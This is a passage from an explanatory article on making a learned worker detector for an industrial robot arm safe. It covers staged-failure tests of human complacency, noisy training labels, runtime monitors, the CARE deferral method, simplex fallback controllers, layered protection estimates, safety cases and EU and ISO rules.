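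Rare failures make the test long. To estimate a miss rate of about 40% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the factory needs about

1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.1² ≈ 92 failures

At one failure in 1,000 approaches and six approaches an hour, that takes more than 15,000 hours of work, or about 48 shifts each for 40 workers.

Even then, the second failure a worker encounters is less informative than the first, because a fright makes people watch the arm again. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues therefore studied the first failure after a run of correct operation, and distinguished missing advice from wrong advice. For the arm, missing advice could be a warning light that stays dark, and wrong advice could be a green light indicating that the arm has slowed when it has not. A factory that counted only first failures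 would need 92 workers, so several factories might have to share a test.

The test has to last long enough for habits to form. In a 2021 study by Ian Reagan and colleagues, 20 drivers each used a partly automated car for four weeks. In one of the two models, a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end as at the beginning. A one-day trial would have missed this. A test of an update also has to last long enough for habits to form, and the people in it should already be used to the old version.

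Nobody should stage these failures with an arm that can hurt someone. A separate scanner could stop the arm before the worker can reach it, while a camera records whether the worker looked up or stepped back in time. Workers should agree beforehand to a study with staged failures, without knowing when they will happen. Similarly, airports insert artificial images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage to see whether screeners notice them.

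Some of the staged failures should involve unfamiliar conditions, such as new overalls or low sun. To compare two detectors, the factory should randomly assign whole teams to one or the other, because a worker who switched between them every hour would form one habit for both.

The results should give the detector's error rate, the share of its errors that people missed and the share of correct slowdowns that they overrode. Joint failures, in which the detector errs and the person misses the error, are too rare to reveal a change in people's behaviour on their own. If the detector errs once in 1,000 approaches and workers begin to miss 40% of its errors instead of 10%, the expected number of joint failures in 1,000 approaches rises only from 0.1 to 0.4, so most factories would still record none.

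## Combining the remedies with monitors and fallbacks

When tests of the detector and the workers reveal failures, the factory can revise the data, the training or both. The order matters because each remedy changes what the others can achieve.

Suppose staged approaches show that the detector misses crouching workers. The developers search the training set and find 1,000 frames of crouching workers, 600 of them labelled "empty". If they train on these labels with the noise-tolerant loss 1 − p, the network will learn to classify such frames as empty, because 60% of the labels are wrong. If reviewers first correct 500 of the wrong labels, only 10% will still be wrong, and the network will learn to detect the workers with the same loss.

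The factory should review and clean the crouching frames before giving them more weight, because otherwise the 600 wrong labels would gain weight too. If the tests also show that the detector misses workers beside the yellow pallet truck, and no training frame contains such a worker, the factory has to record new frames that do.

Once the developers add the failed approaches to the training set, success on them is only weak evidence that the algorithm will handle other crouching workers. They therefore need one set of cases for finding failures and another that they keep sealed for the final estimate. Even the sealed set becomes less reliable if they use it to choose between versions. With 10,000 pictures and 97% accuracy, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good versions could score about 0.3 percentage points above its true accuracy by luck. After retraining, the factory also has to repeat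 its failure-free approaches, because the earlier ones tested a different version.

Some errors will remain. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes how earlier tests and proofs can help contain them. The tests identify kinds of failure and supply alarm thresholds, and the proofs establish limits that a separate program can enforce while the system runs.

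### Monitors that run beside the detector

A runtime monitor separately checks the learned component while it is in use and can trigger a fallback, a simpler safe action such as slowing the arm. It can check the input, the detector's confidence or the outcome.

Very dark, low-contrast or blurry pictures, the examples given in *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of an online textbook on software with machine learning, are the easiest inputs to reject. For less obvious changes, a monitor can measure how far the output of one of the network's last layers lies from the outputs for the nearest training frames. If the developer set the distance threshold so that 1% of ordinary frames exceeded it, a system processing five frames a second would raise a false alarm about every 20 seconds.

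Waiting for three unusual frames in a row would prevent many false alarms, though fewer than if successive frames were less similar. It would also take 0.4 seconds longer. A worker walks 0.64 metres in that time, so the factory would have to add that much to the separation distance.

An input check can also miss a danger when the picture looks ordinary. A frame showing a crouching worker half hidden by a shelf may resemble hundreds of frames of empty floor. A depth camera that reads 0.8 metres too far after being knocked still sends normal-looking pictures.

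Confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that when the detector reports a probability of 90%, it is right about 90% of the time. Developers can check this on held-out pictures. If the detector is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95%, they can convert 95% to 80%. But calibration is also an average, so among the pictures with a converted probability of 80%, the detector might be right about every standing worker and wrong about every crouching one.

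A monitor can check results without judging the prediction. In an example from *Planning for Mistakes*, a learned controller sets a train's speed, and a separate controller brakes if a motion sensor shows the train leaning dangerously in a curve.

### Handing doubtful cases to a person

A system can also pass cases it is unsure about to a person and learn from the answers. Each round of learning changes the model, so an old confidence threshold may no longer be right. The cases that people review are also not a random sample, because they are unusually difficult.

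Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, propose a method called CARE for yes-or-no decisions. For each new case, it works as follows:

1. CARE corrects the AI's answer and confidence, using the differences between the AI's and the person's answers on similar past cases.
2. It compares the corrected confidence with a threshold.
3. If the confidence is higher, the system uses the corrected answer. Otherwise a person decides, and CARE later learns from that decision.

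The threshold depends on how confident the corrected model was when it made mistakes. As a simplified example, suppose a person has reviewed 100 cases and the model was wrong on eight, with confidences of 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80, 0.72 and 0.61. For a permitted error rate of 10%, CARE aims for 5%, because using the same answers for both learning and checking doubles the error bound in its proof. It therefore sets the threshold at 0.80, since the model was wrong with confidence above 0.80 in only five of the 100 cases. The full method also weights past cases differently to correct for how they were selected, and raises the threshold where models trained on different parts of the data disagree.

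Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of a wrong final decision stays within the permitted rate at every step, however poor the AI is. The proof assumes that cases come independently from one unchanging source and that the person is always right.

CARE was tested on four datasets. The table shows results for a permitted error rate of 5%. The last column is for an existing method that sets a threshold on the AI's confidence but does not correct its answers.

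| Dataset | Decision | Final error | Cases sent for review | Sent by the existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Will a car come within a second of a collision? | 4.36% | 26.6% | 50.3% |
| HateBench, with the Perspective detector | Is this text hate speech? | 3.71% | 21.5% | 54.0% |
| iSafetyBench | Does this workplace video show a hazard? | 3.79% | 21.7% | 57.1% |
| ASIMOV | Should a robot carry out this instruction now? | 4.76% | 50.8% | 90.5% |

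CARE sent fewer cases for review as it learned. On the workplace videos, the share fell from 25.3% around the 300th clip to 6.9% among the last 100.

The "human" answers in these experiments came from the datasets' own labels or, for nuPlan, from a more realistic simulation, so no person reviewed anything. If real reviewers were wrong on 10% of the workplace videos they received, the final error would rise by about 2.2 percentage points to about 6%, above the permitted rate.

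The paper states that the error stayed below every permitted rate tested, but in its HateBench results the error was 1.02% where 1% was permitted and as high as 5.31% where 5% was permitted, depending on which of eight hate-speech detectors CARE started from. These excesses may be due to chance. The experiments also used computational shortcuts that the main theorem does not cover.

For the robot arm, an error rate of 5% is far too high, but lowering it means sending more cases for review. At a permitted rate of 1% on nuPlan, CARE sent 74.6% of cases for review. The guarantee also limits only the average error across all cases. If 1% of cases involved crouching workers and the system got all of them wrong, those errors would use only one of the five permitted percentage points. In six kinds of driving situation, the average error was between 3.0% and 4.5%, which is encouraging, but the theorem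 does not guarantee this for each kind.

A person also cannot review a picture in the second before a worker reaches the arm. A factory could use CARE for decisions that can wait, such as sorting yesterday's near-miss videos. A doubtful case beside the moving arm should trigger the slowdown first, and a person can then decide when to resume full speed.

### A simple controller that can take over

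The simplex design combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe with a simple one that engineers can verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and update controllers while a system was running. They have to work out the monitor's switching rule for each use.

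The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose the arm moves towards a worker at 1 metre per second and takes 0.1 seconds to react. The simple controller then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, which takes another 0.2 seconds. In those 0.3 seconds the arm covers 0.20 metres, and a worker walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.48 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch while the arm and the worker are at least 0.68 metres apart.

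If the engineers can prove only that the brakes achieve 2 metres per second squared, the arm may travel 0.35 metres and the worker 0.96, so the monitor has to switch away from the learned controller at 1.31 metres. That is almost twice the previous distance, even though the brakes may be just as good as before.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this limit for mobile robots. Their system has several safe controllers and works out which states each can recover from under the current conditions. They report that it stayed safe when they introduced faults, and that it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

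If the monitor gets its distances from the same camera as the learned detector, it would fail to stop the robot arm when the detector misses a worker. The final stop and the speed limit therefore need their own sensor, such as a laser scanner, their own simple logic and a direct connection to the brakes. The detector can then set the speed, but only up to the limit at which the scanner could still stop the arm in time. This loses some of the time saved, because the scanner will also stop the arm for a trolley.

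If the scanner stops sending a signal, the arm should stop. *Planning for Mistakes* makes the same point about train doors, which should not close when the software that reads their pressure sensors has crashed. Keeping the stop function separate from the detector also lets engineers retrain the detector without invalidating the stop function's proof and braking tests.

Adding a separate safety mechanism can improve safety more than making a component more reliable. *Safety*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives an example from the engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases the gas in time can make even a thin-walled tank safe.

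Stopping is not always the right fallback. A car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

### Multiplying the layers of protection

Engineers often estimate the risk of an accident in a process plant by multiplying the failure probabilities of successive safeguards, a method called layer-of-protection analysis. Wen applied it to the gas-liquid separator mentioned earlier, which may explode if its inflow valve fails and pressure builds up.

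| Layer | Probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary process control | 0.01 |
| Operator responds to an alarm | 0.1 |
| Automatic safety system | 0.01 |
| Operator shuts the plant down by hand | 0.01 |

Wen assumed that something is always disturbing the process, so the starting probability is 1. The probability of an accident is then

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

or one in ten million. His more detailed model was a Bayesian network, which links causes to effects and allows one cause to affect several layers. Its estimates, from 7.6 in a million to 1.1 in ten thousand, are 76 to 1,100 times as high.

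Dependence between the layers accounts for only part of this difference, because the inputs differ too. In the network, the sensor alone fails with a probability of 10.5% to 21.5%, compared with 1% for the whole first layer in the multiplication. The network also includes many human factors, such as mental fatigue, which has a probability of 20% to 30%. Isolating the effect of dependence would require running both calculations with the same inputs.

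Wen compares both results with a third figure, 8.15 in ten thousand, for the plant's automatic systems without any people. That figure appears to rest on a mistake. He lists a 1.25% probability of failure per year for a pressure sensor that fails 500 times per million hours. But 1.25% is the probability that the sensor survives the year's 8,760 hours, since e^(−0.0005 × 8,760) = 0.0125. Without repairs, its probability of failing that year would be almost 99%.

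These numbers are for conventional control, but dependence between layers affects learned detectors in the same way. If a power failure disabled all four layers once in 100,000 demands, the accident probability would rise from one in ten million to about one in 100,000, however good the individual layers were.

For two layers that each fail with probability q, engineers often describe dependence with a factor β, the share of failures that have a common cause and disable both. The probability that both fail is roughly

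βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.01, this is one in 10,000 if β is zero, about one in 930 if β is 10%, and one in 200 if β is 50%.

Two person detectors trained on the same frames would have a high β, because both would learn from frames in which crouching workers were missing or mislabelled. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to such shared faults, which is why simplex designs rely on different algorithms or sensors. Different training data would not help if both detectors shared a camera with a dusty lens. A camera and a laser scanner fail together less often, but steam could blind both, or a forklift could knock the bracket that holds them.

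A factory can measure how often both layers fail together by checking what the second layer did each time the first one failed. If the scanner misses 1% of workers overall but missed 20 of the 50 whom the camera missed, the estimated rate at which both miss a worker is the camera's miss rate multiplied by 40%, not 1%.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "this arm will not injure a worker during these tasks". The factory breaks that claim down into smaller claims, each with its own evidence.

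| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The training data show workers in every expected pose, with few wrong labels | Careful review of a random sample; records of who labelled each frame | Poses that nobody expected |
| Small disturbances do not change the detector's output | Certificates; tests with noise and blur | Fog, new clothing and wrong outputs that stay the same |
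| The detector misses fewer than one approach in 1,000 | 3,000 approaches without a miss | Other tasks and later versions |
| The arm stops in time when the detector fails | Proof for the simple controller; measured braking distances | Failures of the scanner |
| Workers respond safely to failures and warnings | Tests during normal work, with rare staged failures | Habits that take longer to form |
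| Conditions remain as they were in the tests | Alarms from the runtime monitor; near-miss records | Changes that the monitor does not measure |

The fourth claim matters most because it limits the harm if the others are wrong. If the scanner reliably stops the arm, a weak result for the third claim might only slow production, but if the arm relies on the camera alone, the whole safety case depends on that result.

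A reviewer has to check whether each piece of evidence is strong enough, whether the smaller claims together establish the main one, and whether any claims are missing. Even if the factory is 95% confident in each of the six claims, its confidence that all six are true could be as low as 70%.

*Safety* lists the usual criticisms of safety cases: the reasoning is informal, reviewers tend to accept what the document says instead of looking for missing hazards, and readers may mistake it for a proof. A safety case does help outsiders find weak claims, but only if they can see the evidence. The self-driving company Aurora has published the structure of its safety case without the evidence.

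### What the rules ask for

As of October 2026, the main rules and standards stand as follows:

| Document | Covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | High-risk AI systems | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Voluntary; published in December 2024, due for revision |
| UL 4600 | Self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products | Voluntary; third edition published in 2023 |
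| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their work cells | Voluntary; new edition published in 2025 |
| European aviation guidance | Machine learning in aviation | Guidance since 2024; detailed rules proposed in November 2025 |

Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and account for the setting where the system will be used. A factory whose frames show hardly any crouching workers would have to address that gap. The article sets no maximum share of wrong labels.

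Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. Where appropriate, developers must also guard against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. If a system continues to learn in use, as one with CARE would, developers must limit the risk that its own biased outputs distort what it learns next. Article 9 also requires tests against measures and thresholds that the developer has set in advance.

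These duties were due to start in August 2026 for many systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Machinery has such a law, so a robot maker needs to check how that law and these duties apply together.

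ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), calls for a safety argument specific to each project, on the grounds that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on how to make it safe enough. It has chapters on the whole life of a dataset, virtual and physical testing, and rechecking the argument while vehicles are in use. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 but lists two preliminary revision projects as abandoned.

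UL 4600 also centres on a safety case and sets no pass mark for a detector. It requires an independent assessment and continuing measurements that show whether the claims still hold on the road.

The new ISO 10218 applies most directly to the robot arm. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, its first part replaces the 2011 edition, clarifies the requirements for safety functions and adds new ones for cybersecurity. The Robot Report adds that it now includes requirements for collaborative robots that used to be in ISO/TS 15066, the source of the distance formula. *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, by the robot maker Universal Robots, counts more than twenty required safety functions, up from a few in 2011.

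In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The agency asks for "learning assurance", evidence that the data, the training process and the trained model each meet their requirements. In 2025 it proposed turning this guidance into more detailed specifications, and public consultation on the proposal ran until February 2026.

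The National Academies committee found that government guidance on AI cannot by itself meet the strict requirements of safety-critical systems. It noted that many such systems must be safe without human intervention, whereas medical imaging software can rely on a doctor who remains responsible for the patient. It also expected that existing rules on changes and updates would need to be expanded for machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 already has a section on retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying a model. A factory that retrains its detector every month would have to repeat all of those steps each time, or retrain less often.
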